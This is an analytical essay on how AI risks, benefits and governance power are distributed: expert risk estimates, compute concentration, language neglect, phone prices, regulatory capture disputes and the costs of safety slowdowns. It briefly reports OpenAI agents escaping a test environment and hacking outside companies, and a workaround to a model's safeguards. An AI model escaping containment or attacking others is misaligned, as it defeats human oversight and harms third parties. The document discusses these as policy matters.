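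The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from "power centralization" by 2030 at 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) if governments and companies do nothing new about AI, and at 11% if they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. These estimates come from at most 80 of the 272 experts, since only 80 claimed expertise in this risk.

The 18% figure covers more than the chance of a dictatorship. The risk's full name includes "unfair distribution of benefits", and "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or damage such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. So one expert may have imagined permanent tyranny while another imagined a large transfer of income from workers to shareholders. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds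 may not be equivalent.

A threshold in dollars also makes harm to poor people look smaller. If a disaster cost 50 million people half of their $1,000 yearly incomes, the loss would be $25 billion, well below the threshold for a catastrophe. If it cost five million people half of their $60,000 yearly incomes, the loss would be $150 billion and would count as catastrophic. The scale has other measures, such as deaths and violations of rights, that might reflect the harm to the poorer group, but experts who found money easiest to estimate may have relied on it.

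Few of the experts came from places where people live on $1,000 a year. Of the 211 whose region is on record, 167 were in North America or Europe, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. The survey also asked about 14 sectors of the economy, adapted from a North American classification that has no category for informal work. The experts rated agriculture, which was grouped with mining, construction and manufacturing, among the less vulnerable sectors because it uses little AI. That may be reasonable for a farm in Iowa, but it is a poor guide to the risks for a smallholder who depends on an automated system for credit or food aid.

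Above all, the scores are opinions. Reading other people's reasons can correct misunderstandings but also spread mistakes. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but counted only catastrophes that killed around 800 million people. The Delphi experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference because the same events could cause several catastrophes at once.

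The ratings of who is vulnerable deserve more trust than the probabilities because they require less foresight and the experts agreed on them more. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median rating of "moderately vulnerable".

### Where the decisions are made

Counting computers makes it easier to see who is in a position to decide. The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives figures for 2025. Its computing shares cover the 500 largest known AI clusters.

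| | Share of computing power | Notable AI models | Share of world population (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 59 | 4% |
| China | 15% | 35 | 17% |
| All other countries | 10% | 13 | 79% |

Per person, the United States has more than 100 times as much of this computing power as the countries in the bottom row. The figures leave out clusters that their owners have kept secret, and they show where the machines are rather than who uses them. Someone in Lagos can use a model running in Virginia, but the company that runs it can change the model, raise the price or withdraw the service, and Nigeria's government can do little about it.

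Two small places in the bottom row still have some power over the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML has at least 80% of the world market for the most advanced chip-making machines, and TSMC in Taiwan has a similar share of the production of leading chips. This gives the Netherlands and Taiwan real influence over how fast AI develops. Countries without such companies, such as Bolivia, don't have that influence.

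Companies produced 91% of the notable models. The UN panel explains that private firms therefore make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and who gets access. They also set the level of danger at which they would withhold a model. Government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.

UN figures cited by the panel show that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the main international discussions of AI governance. The wide attendance in Geneva suggests that this is improving, but attending gives a government no power over what a developer in California releases. Even in advanced economies, the panel found, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, so Belgium may depend on a developer's own assurances nearly as much as Ghana does.

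These findings are probably cautious. The journalist Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair, told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, The National reported. She summed up one of the panel's conclusions as "the power is concentrating".

### Languages that developers neglect

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but AI developers build and test for a small fraction of them. The UN panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages now have enough data and digital infrastructure to be meaningfully included in AI systems, so a lack of data explains only part of the neglect.

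Cost helps explain why AI systems are checked less thoroughly in smaller languages. Suppose it costs $500,000 to check a medical translation system thoroughly in one language. That is half a cent per speaker for a language with 100 million speakers, but a dollar per speaker, or 200 times as much, for one with 500,000. A company that compares the cost with what it can earn will leave the smaller language unchecked, even if a wrong translation would hurt its speakers just as badly.

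Errors in medical translations are especially hard for patients to catch. Anyone who reads both languages would immediately notice "insecticides" in place of "antibiotics", but patients who need the translation don't read both. Clinics with bilingual staff can correct the mistake, but they are likely to depend on the software least.

Safeguards also work less well in languages other than English. The panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little digital text, and that protections against misuse may not fit local habits. A filter trained on American bank fraud could miss a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. A criminal in London can also exploit this weakness by putting a dangerous request through a translation tool, so better safeguards in languages such as Amharic would help protect English speakers too.

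The panel's finding that the Global South is "disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse risks" is plausible, but it is based on poorer countries' lack of capacity to resist and recover, not on a count of victims. The panel itself says most evidence about AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking places.

Counts of harm, where they exist, can be hard to compare between regions. The panel cites an estimate that people have used AI and similar tools to turn images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South into sexual deepfakes. This is strong evidence of serious harm, but it doesn't show that these children are in more danger than European children, because the panel gives no equivalent figure for Europe.

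### Gaining and losing at the same time

More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, so the benefits reach far beyond the companies. According to the UN panel, the leading developers' combined annual revenue rose from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $70 billion in 2026. But revenue is a poor measure of who benefits, because customers normally value a service at more than they pay for it, and many people use chatbots for free.

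Some of the clearest gains are in poorer countries. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and thousands of them kept their sight. The programme worked because a network of clinics already existed to treat the people the software identified. In a district without an eye surgeon, the same software would mostly identify people who could not get treatment there. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said more generally in the press release of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI that the benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data.

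Rich countries bear some of the losses too. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers. A 23-year-old programmer may get more done with AI and still find it harder to get a first job. Danish data, however, show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The UN panel takes the contrast as evidence that a country's institutions influence how AI affects its workers. That may be right, but the findings come from different studies, and differences in timing or method could explain some of the gap.

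Chatbot users, too, can both benefit and be harmed. Many value a patient, agreeable system, but the panel links chatbots' tendency to confirm whatever a user believes to several severe mental health crises, some of which ended in death. The term "AI user" covers both the student who learns algebra from a chatbot and the teenager whom a chatbot encourages to harm himself, and they may be the same person at different times.

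This makes it hard to divide the world into winners and losers by country or occupation. The three-party model works better because one person can have several roles in it, each to a different degree. It also highlights people who have no offsetting gain, such as a woman whose face appears in a deepfake and who had no say in the release of the tool that made it.

### Environmental costs

AI can harm people even when no AI system makes a decision about them. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) trace AI's environmental effects from mines through chip factories and data centres to electronic waste. They conclude that the harm falls disproportionately on marginalised communities, while a few well-resourced actors receive the benefits.

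Who bears the harm depends on its type. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a data centre in Virginia warms Bangladesh as much as Virginia. Its emission is a public bad, the reverse of a public good, though low-lying countries lose more from the warming. Water shortages and toxic waste affect people closer to the source. People who live beside a mine or data centre may also receive wages or tax revenue from it, but people downstream generally don't.

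Emissions at the largest technology companies have been rising. Schön and colleagues report that Google's were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019 despite gains in efficiency, and that Microsoft has reported an increase of 29% since 2020, which they attribute largely to AI infrastructure. Efficiency gains can fail to reduce emissions because they can also increase usage, which economists call a rebound effect. If each request to a model takes half as much electricity but people make three times as many requests, total electricity use rises by 50%.

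The assessment focuses mainly on indirect harm, which is harder to trace. For example, AI that makes drilling cheaper could lead oil companies to extract more, and measuring data centres' electricity use would miss the resulting emissions. Schön and colleagues illustrate such effects with case studies of farming, oil and gas, and waste management.

Their evidence shows ways harm can occur, but it does not measure how much of it each group bears. They reviewed existing literature, and one of them chose which sources to include. Because most of the sources were in English, they may have missed research from some of the communities they believe suffer most. They also interviewed six experts, two for each case study, but they say the interviews only illustrate the argument.

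### The disappearing cheap phone

AI is also making phones more expensive. The market research firm IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). IDC mainly blames a shortage of memory chips. Phones and AI data centres use the same two basic kinds of memory, and long-term contracts and AI orders now take up roughly half of memory makers' capacity.

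The shortage hits cheap phones hardest because memory makes up a larger share of their cost. Suppose the memory in a $150 phone costs $30 and the memory in a $1,000 phone costs $60. If memory prices double, the price of the cheap phone must rise 20% to cover the increase, and the price of the expensive one only 6%. IDC's regional forecasts fit this pattern. Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) reports that IDC expects shipments in 2027 to fall 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa, against 3% in the United States, where more people buy premium phones and pay for them in instalments.

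The drop from 533 million to 180 million somewhat overstates the loss, because a phone whose price rises from $190 to $210 leaves the under-$200 category but is still on sale. Such price rises can explain only a small part of the fall. IDC's totals imply that shipments of phones costing $200 or more will rise by only about 36 million, while shipments of cheaper phones will fall by about 353 million. Most of the drop is therefore lost sales, though some of the people who don't buy will keep an old phone for longer.

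Forecasts in this market also change quickly. In August, IDC still expected 285 million phones under $200 in 2027. Counterpoint, another research firm, predicts that total shipments will fall 6% that year, about half the decline IDC expects.

Some companies gain from the shortage. Mediasat reports that memory makers' revenue will grow four- to fivefold in 2026. Popal (2026), an analyst at IDC, expects Apple, Samsung and Huawei to benefit and some smaller Android brands to fail.

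Economists call this kind of harm a pecuniary externality, meaning that one buyer's demand hurts other buyers by raising the price. They usually don't count it as a market failure, because sellers gain what buyers lose. In a sum of costs and benefits, the extra $40 that a market trader in Kampala pays for a phone cancels out the extra $40 that the phone maker and its suppliers receive. The three-party model counts the loss and the gain separately. The trader is exposed, the memory maker benefits, and the cloud companies that placed the orders had no reason to think about either.

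A trader who can't afford the phone loses more than $40, because in much of East Africa a phone is also a bank account, and for most people it is the only way to use AI. The shortage can therefore deny some of AI's benefits to people who already bear some of its burdens. IDC doesn't expect the shortage to ease before the second half of 2028, and even then it expects the new memory factories to supply AI and servers first.

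## Does the language of common danger strengthen those who control AI?

The Civil Aeronautics Board regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new trunk carrier, an airline that flies the main long-distance routes, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Political scientists call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of the officials or rules that should restrain it. Critics think that talk of a danger to all humanity could do the same for the leading AI companies:

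1. A danger to everyone seems to call for control by people who understand it.
2. Most of those people work for a few companies in a few countries.
3. Governments therefore write rules around what these companies already do.
4. Rivals who can't afford to follow the rules, and outsiders who had no part in writing them, lose out.

The language of common danger can strengthen those who control AI even if nobody is lying about the danger. A company can sincerely fear its own products and still prefer the rules that suit it best.

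### The dispute of 2026

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. A week later, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, quoted in CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools that can "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

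The letter is not binding. It calls for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). But SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that all of the first 1,134 signatories worked at companies building frontier models. These signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

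In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for independent evaluators inside every frontier company, limits on the pace of development in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Later that month, the heads of the leading companies signed an accord with President Trump, but it is voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". On 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he still opposes a general pause.

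David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture". He said the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but developers of small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He had made a similar accusation in October 2025, after Anthropic supported a California transparency law, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

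### Does a common danger call for control by experts?

Some people fear AI as much as Amodei does but have proposed remedies that would take power away from the leading companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants hard caps on computing power and strict liability, which makes developers of the most dangerous systems pay for harm even if they were careful. So a common danger does not by itself give the companies' experts control. That tends to happen when governments also want development to continue, because somebody then has to judge which models are safe enough.

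The UN panel's findings mostly support the critics' claim that the expertise is concentrated in a few companies. But the companies would have that expertise however the danger was described, and they keep control if governments do nothing. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reports that in September Sacks told Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and should "go ahead" and slow down if their models scared them. This would leave the decision about slowing down to the two companies he accuses of seeking too much control.

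His suggestion also faces a prisoner's dilemma, since a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Amodei answers that a single company breaking its voluntary promises is enough to put the public at risk, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports.

If the companies agree to slow down, they may break competition law. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the result would be a cartel. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies in a price war would also like the government to help them stop competing. An agreement not to release any model that helps people design a virus would still let companies compete on everything else, but an agreement not to train larger models this year would protect whoever is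 ahead now.

### Whom each rule binds

Legislators tend to write rules around existing practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills with international approaches and finds the same few measures recurring, including written safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessments. The largest developers already do versions of all three. Such rules burden those developers least, though they are also the easiest to defend, because someone has shown that they are feasible.

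Amodei's five principles go beyond current law. The table uses summaries of them from La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed column.

| Proposed rule | Whom it binds | Whom it spares | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally | American frontier developers | Smaller developers | The public; companies that already write such assessments |
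| Tests by government or licensed auditors, with power to block a model | American frontier developers | Smaller developers | People whom an attack would harm; auditors |
| Evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's | American frontier developers | Smaller developers | Regulators; companies that already have evaluators |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one | Whoever has just built such a model | Foreign developers; probably some safety research | The public; foreign rivals |
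| No training or use above set capability levels without matching safeguards | The companies closest to those levels | Developers well below them | The public; companies whose safeguards resemble the official standard |

Anthropic can reply that these duties would fall on it first. It builds some of the most capable models, so a regulator with the power to block them could stop its products before almost anyone else's. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) also proposed fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue. A company that wanted only to burden others would be unlikely to propose these rules.

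Yet a rule can cost its proposer money and still be profitable. If a rule costs the leading company $100 million a year but stops a rival from taking $300 million of its profits, the leader comes out $200 million ahead. Judging whether the leader benefits therefore requires looking at how the rule affects its position relative to its competitors.

The waiting period would do little to extend the leading company's lead over domestic rivals. Suppose company A finishes a model in January and company B finishes an equally good one in April. With a 90-day wait, A can use its model to build the next one from April and B from July, so A is still three months ahead. A Chinese company that finished the same model in April could use it immediately and would catch up with A. The rule therefore gives foreign competitors an advantage, which is one reason Amodei wants tighter limits on China's access to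 chips.

### The computing threshold

Fixed costs are a heavier burden for small companies than for large ones. If a year of audits costs $20 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million.

Anthropic's June framework avoids most of this problem by covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Floating-point operations measure the total arithmetic used in training. The company that earns $100 million would be exempt unless its research and development spending passed the $1 billion threshold.

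By October, a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks objected that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is about a hundredth of what the leading models use. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, but that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

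He is right that a fixed line covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. California and New York have both set theirs ten times higher. But if a law keeps the financial test from the June framework, a company that crosses the computing line must also meet that test before the law applies to it. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup meeting the threshold. The magazine countered that a handful of promising startups arguably could. According to Lawfare, startups also dispute that such exemptions spare them extra costs. A large customer might, for example, demand the same audits from every supplier.

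A law can also increase duties by tier. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the office of Rep. Trahan, any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers in the middle tier would also need an annual audit. Licensed outside bodies would assess only "very large" developers, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, counts roughly five companies in that tier.

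Every exemption reduces safety, however. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter. Anthropic itself expects that dangerous models may need less computing power in future, and suggests that a threshold based on capability may then make sense. Such a threshold could bind a company of ten people if its model could help design a virus, so a law cannot cover every dangerous model and also exempt every small company.

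The proposals also leave out some kinds of harm. The June framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make those three worse. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that under the October draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If a credit-scoring system wrongly refused loans to a million informal workers and each lost $500, the total would be half the financial threshold. Other laws could deal with that system, and Anthropic wants states to stay free to pass them. But a legislature that thinks it has dealt with AI safety may be slow to return to the subject.

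### Who pays the inspectors?

Critics also doubt that the evaluators would be independent. In September, Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator. The American Conservative objects that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

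The Accenture contract is the more worrying of the two. A firm that earns $200 million a year from a client has an obvious reason to keep that client happy, regardless of who its staff are married to. Anthropic's framework warns that companies may shop for lenient evaluators. It suggests that government or a common industry fund could pay for evaluations, and that highly rated evaluators could be assigned at random. Direct payment by the company being inspected falls well short of these proposals.

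In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a generally sympathetic commentary, TheZvi worries instead that the rules will be too weak. Companies that let evaluators in have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets, and a determined company could fill a risk report with words that reveal little. Weak inspection would also suit the leading companies, because they would gain public trust without giving up much freedom.

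Stronger powers would make the regulator more useful and also more worth capturing. In June, Anthropic suggested that an agency might act only on specific violations, and perhaps only through the courts. By November, Amodei wanted a qualified agency to set capability thresholds and block models that lacked matching safeguards, even if the models posed no imminent danger. Compared with a duty to publish test results, that is closer to the airline board's power to decide who may fly.

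Anthropic's June framework says that following federal rules should not give a company immunity, and Amodei repeated this in November. That doesn't fit one part of the accusation, Sacks's claim in September that the companies wanted an approval process to replace product liability, the law that makes a company pay for harm its products cause. The leading companies also haven't acted as a bloc. Anthropic was the only major AI company that publicly backed California's law before it passed, which is odd if they all expected it to protect them from competition. By early December, Congress had passed none of the rules that Amodei wanted, so there was still no new regulator to capture.

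### When protection becomes a club good

A company can also control access to a dangerous technology without any law. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* compares Anthropic to a drug company that supplies a risky new medicine only to approved patients and carefully monitors how they use it.

There is a strong case for restricting such a model, because criminals can use it to find the same flaws that defenders would fix. But restriction makes protection a club good, a benefit reserved for members. Suppose an organisation needs a year to find and fix the flaws in its own systems, and criminals obtain an equally capable model eight months after the first approved users do. An approved organisation that starts immediately is exposed for four months, while one that can't start until criminals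 have the model is exposed for twelve.

Outsiders still get some of the benefit. If an approved user finds a flaw in a web browser and the browser's maker publishes a fix, a clinic in Accra receives it with the next update. But approved users have little reason to search the clinic's own records system for flaws. The published fix may also show attackers where the browser flaw was, so a clinic that updates late could be in more danger for a while.

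Samm Sacks, a specialist in US-China technology relations, told Capelouto (2026), in *Why we can’t rely on governments to handle AI safety*, that "cyber vulnerabilities don't map neatly onto state borders". A list of approved users for an AI model that follows a company's existing customers, or its government's alliances, will therefore leave out some organisations whose failure would affect everyone. Large software makers belong on any such list, since their fixes reach the most people. After that, a company could reasonably favour organisations that run essential services and have no other way to check them for vulnerabilities. It could let a foreign hospital network use the model while keeping it on the company's servers and monitoring every request.

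Knowledge about a danger is easier to share than the tool that revealed it. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts said the attack would take an impractical amount of computing, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to set up an emergency review group. Every government could read the warning, but Anthropic decided when to issue it and kept the models private.

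Governments can also restrict access to AI models. Anthropic later released Fable, a version of Mythos with strict safeguards, to the public. Within days, American officials learned of a way around some of those safeguards and demanded that the company withdraw the model. Hyperdimensional notes that it is unclear which officials were involved or how serious the weakness was. Users in other countries could lose access because of a decision that nobody had fully explained even to Americans.

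### Concentrated power as a danger in itself

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe count control of AI by a few as one such catastrophe. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, warns that superhuman AI could disempower most of humanity by moving much of economic and social life into systems run by a handful of giant companies, which might then take over governments or be taken over by them. Saeri and colleagues likewise included "power centralization", with its 18% estimate, among the AI risks in their survey. On this view, critics who object to concentrated power are working on AI safety, even if they dislike the term.

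Aguirre also fears the opposite problem, that AI will spread the ability to create weapons of mass destruction. The two fears conflict. Suppose each organisation that holds a dangerous model has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster, through misuse or theft. Suppose also that a single holder would have a 10% chance of using the model to seize lasting power, and that this chance is divided by the number of holders, because they can resist one another.

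| Holders | Chance of misuse or theft | Chance that one seizes power | Rough total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.01% | 63% |

These invented figures illustrate why neither a monopoly nor a free-for-all is necessarily safest. They assume that the holders are real rivals. Ten companies that act together count as one holder, so a cartel is a safety concern.

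Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defend this kind of rivalry in a memo that Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) describes. They present commercial and national competition as a counterweight to concentrated power, to be combined with common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Such competition would also suit OpenAI. It may stop one company from dominating the others, but it gives no say to people who neither own nor control any of them.

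Releasing model weights openly spreads power much more widely. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic did not sign an open letter this summer defending open weights. In its own statement, the company warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments, but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so its caution also helps its business, though an open release cannot be undone.

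Part of the conflict disappears if many people share the decisions about a model that only a few organisations hold. Courts, legislatures, outside evaluators and foreign governments could each have some power over what the model's owner does without having a copy themselves. Aguirre's caps on computing would work similarly. He thinks governments could enforce them because only a handful of companies control the supply of specialised chips. His plan against concentrated power therefore depends on concentrated power further up the supply chain, and whoever controls the chips would need oversight too.

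### A contest between two powers

The accusation of shutting out rivals best fits Amodei's proposals for China. InfoCom reports that he wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access from China to data centres. He also wants stricter measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Amodei argues that a larger American lead would allow companies to be careful. That lead would also protect their profits, and Chinese developers have no vote on the American politicians who would approve these measures.

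The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the September plan as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Talk of a race also serves the leading companies, because it gives American developers an argument against almost any limit. Trump, for example, rejected a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins".

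Other countries still have some access to the technology. Hot Air reports that Chinese companies released the weights of new flagship models nearly every month this year, and that these cost up to 30 times less to use than American models. A startup in Nairobi can build on one of them without permission from the US government.

In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Even cooperation between the United States and China can leave other countries out. Amodei welcomed recent US steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If a model made in either country failed in Indonesian hospitals, Indonesia would depend on one of the two governments to share what it knew.

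It makes sense to start with the United States and China, because they have most of the known computing power for AI and two governments can usually agree faster than 160. An agreement that kept both from building an uncontrollable system would protect Indonesians as much as anyone. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a wider pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Indonesia could probably sign that easily, but signing would not help its government determine whether the hospital software was safe, or oblige anyone in California or Beijing to find out.

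## Who would bear the cost of making AI safer or slower?

Precaution has drawbacks, and the people who bear them may not be the people it protects. When a company tests a model for longer, it earns money from the model later. Its customers have to wait, and so do patients who hope that AI will find them a cure. Depending on its length, a delay could set back one company by a few weeks or whole countries by years of economic growth.

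### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company wants time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and it may wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

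WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites Amodei's remark that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, its six-week delay uses up half its lead, while everyone else can free ride on any safety the delay provides. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, adds that a company that holds back risks losing customers, investors and its best researchers. OpenAI also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks this autumn to tighten security and run more tests on its Astra model. It then released Astra although the testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

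Anthropic's delay doesn't seem to have cost investors money, at least at first. The company's shares rose 15.9% that day. Shareholders may think that a careful company is less likely to cause a disaster or provoke a ban, but they may also have been reacting to weekend rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption. They will lose money if the next model is late and customers switch to a rival.

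Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. TheZvi agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

Some people who fear AI want a delay far longer than any company could sustain alone. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants American developers to pause research and development as soon as possible while the US government seeks a deal with China.

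### Taking computing power from customers or from research

A company that uses more computing power for safety must take it from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that can take it from either customers or capability research, the work of building stronger models. At the start, 50% of the laboratory's computing power goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. Over 18 months, its AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts.

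Gan sets the baseline chance that humans permanently lose control of AI during those 18 months at 75%. The figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, and Gan does not present it as an estimate. Gan also ran the model with a baseline of 25%.

Suppose a regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the value of the service they would have had in that period, or about two months' worth. If that loss is spread evenly over the period, safety's share of computing power can rise from 5% to 14.8%, while customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%. Customers lose 22% of their computing power but only 11.5% of its value, because Gan assumes diminishing returns. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers the risk to 51% for the same loss to customers, because anything researchers learn early protects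 people for longer. With the lower baseline, the risk falls from 25% to 14%.

The alternative is to slow capability research. This reduces the danger by 25% more for each unit of computing power moved, because safety researchers get more time before each new level of capability arrives. But customers also lose out, because they wait longer for better models and for the computing power that will be freed when capability research finishes. Which source of computing power requires the smaller sacrifice depends on how much of the freed power customers could use.

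| When capability research finishes | Risk reduction per unit of lost service: customers pay | Risk reduction per unit of lost service: research pays |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed power | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Customers can use none of it | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The answer also depends on how the laboratory initially divides its computing power. If research takes more than 64%, it becomes the better source of computing power for safety in both cases, because losing one percentage point then delays research very little. Anthropic's stock market filing implies that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. On that figure, Anthropic should take the computing power for safety from its capability research, and accept slower progress there. However, the 73% includes free users and the company's internal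 use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

In Gan's model, all customers are alike, so it leaves out how the cost would be divided among them. When a service is scarce, companies usually raise the price or serve their largest customers first, so a small clinic may lose access before a bank does. The model also has only one laboratory and a regulator who can always tell safety research from capability research, although the two overlap.

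### Growth against extinction

A slowdown of several years would affect far more people than one company's customers. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan want the United States to prepare for the possibility of slowing AI, but they warn that this could mean giving up some of the benefits of progress, such as new cures and abundant robotic labour.

The economist Chad Jones has built models of this trade-off. He is on leave from Stanford and works at Anthropic, but Platypus Economics, a newsletter that explains his framework, notes that the two papers it draws on came before the move. In the simplest version, from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), AI makes consumption grow at a rate g each year but also carries a yearly risk δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to run it before stopping for good. It maximises

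e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

the chance of surviving T years times the well-being, u, that people get from what they can then consume. The best time to stop is when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI adds g to consumption and puts a fraction δ of everybody's life at risk, so it is worth having only while the value of life is low enough relative to consumption. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

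Suppose it is worth six times today's consumption. The result then depends almost entirely on how much benefit extra wealth brings.

| How well-being rises with consumption | When to stop | How much richer people are | Chance of catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without limit: u = 6 + ln c | 40 years | 55 times as rich | 33% |
| Towards a ceiling: u = 7 − 1/c | 4.5 years | 1.6 times as rich | 4% |

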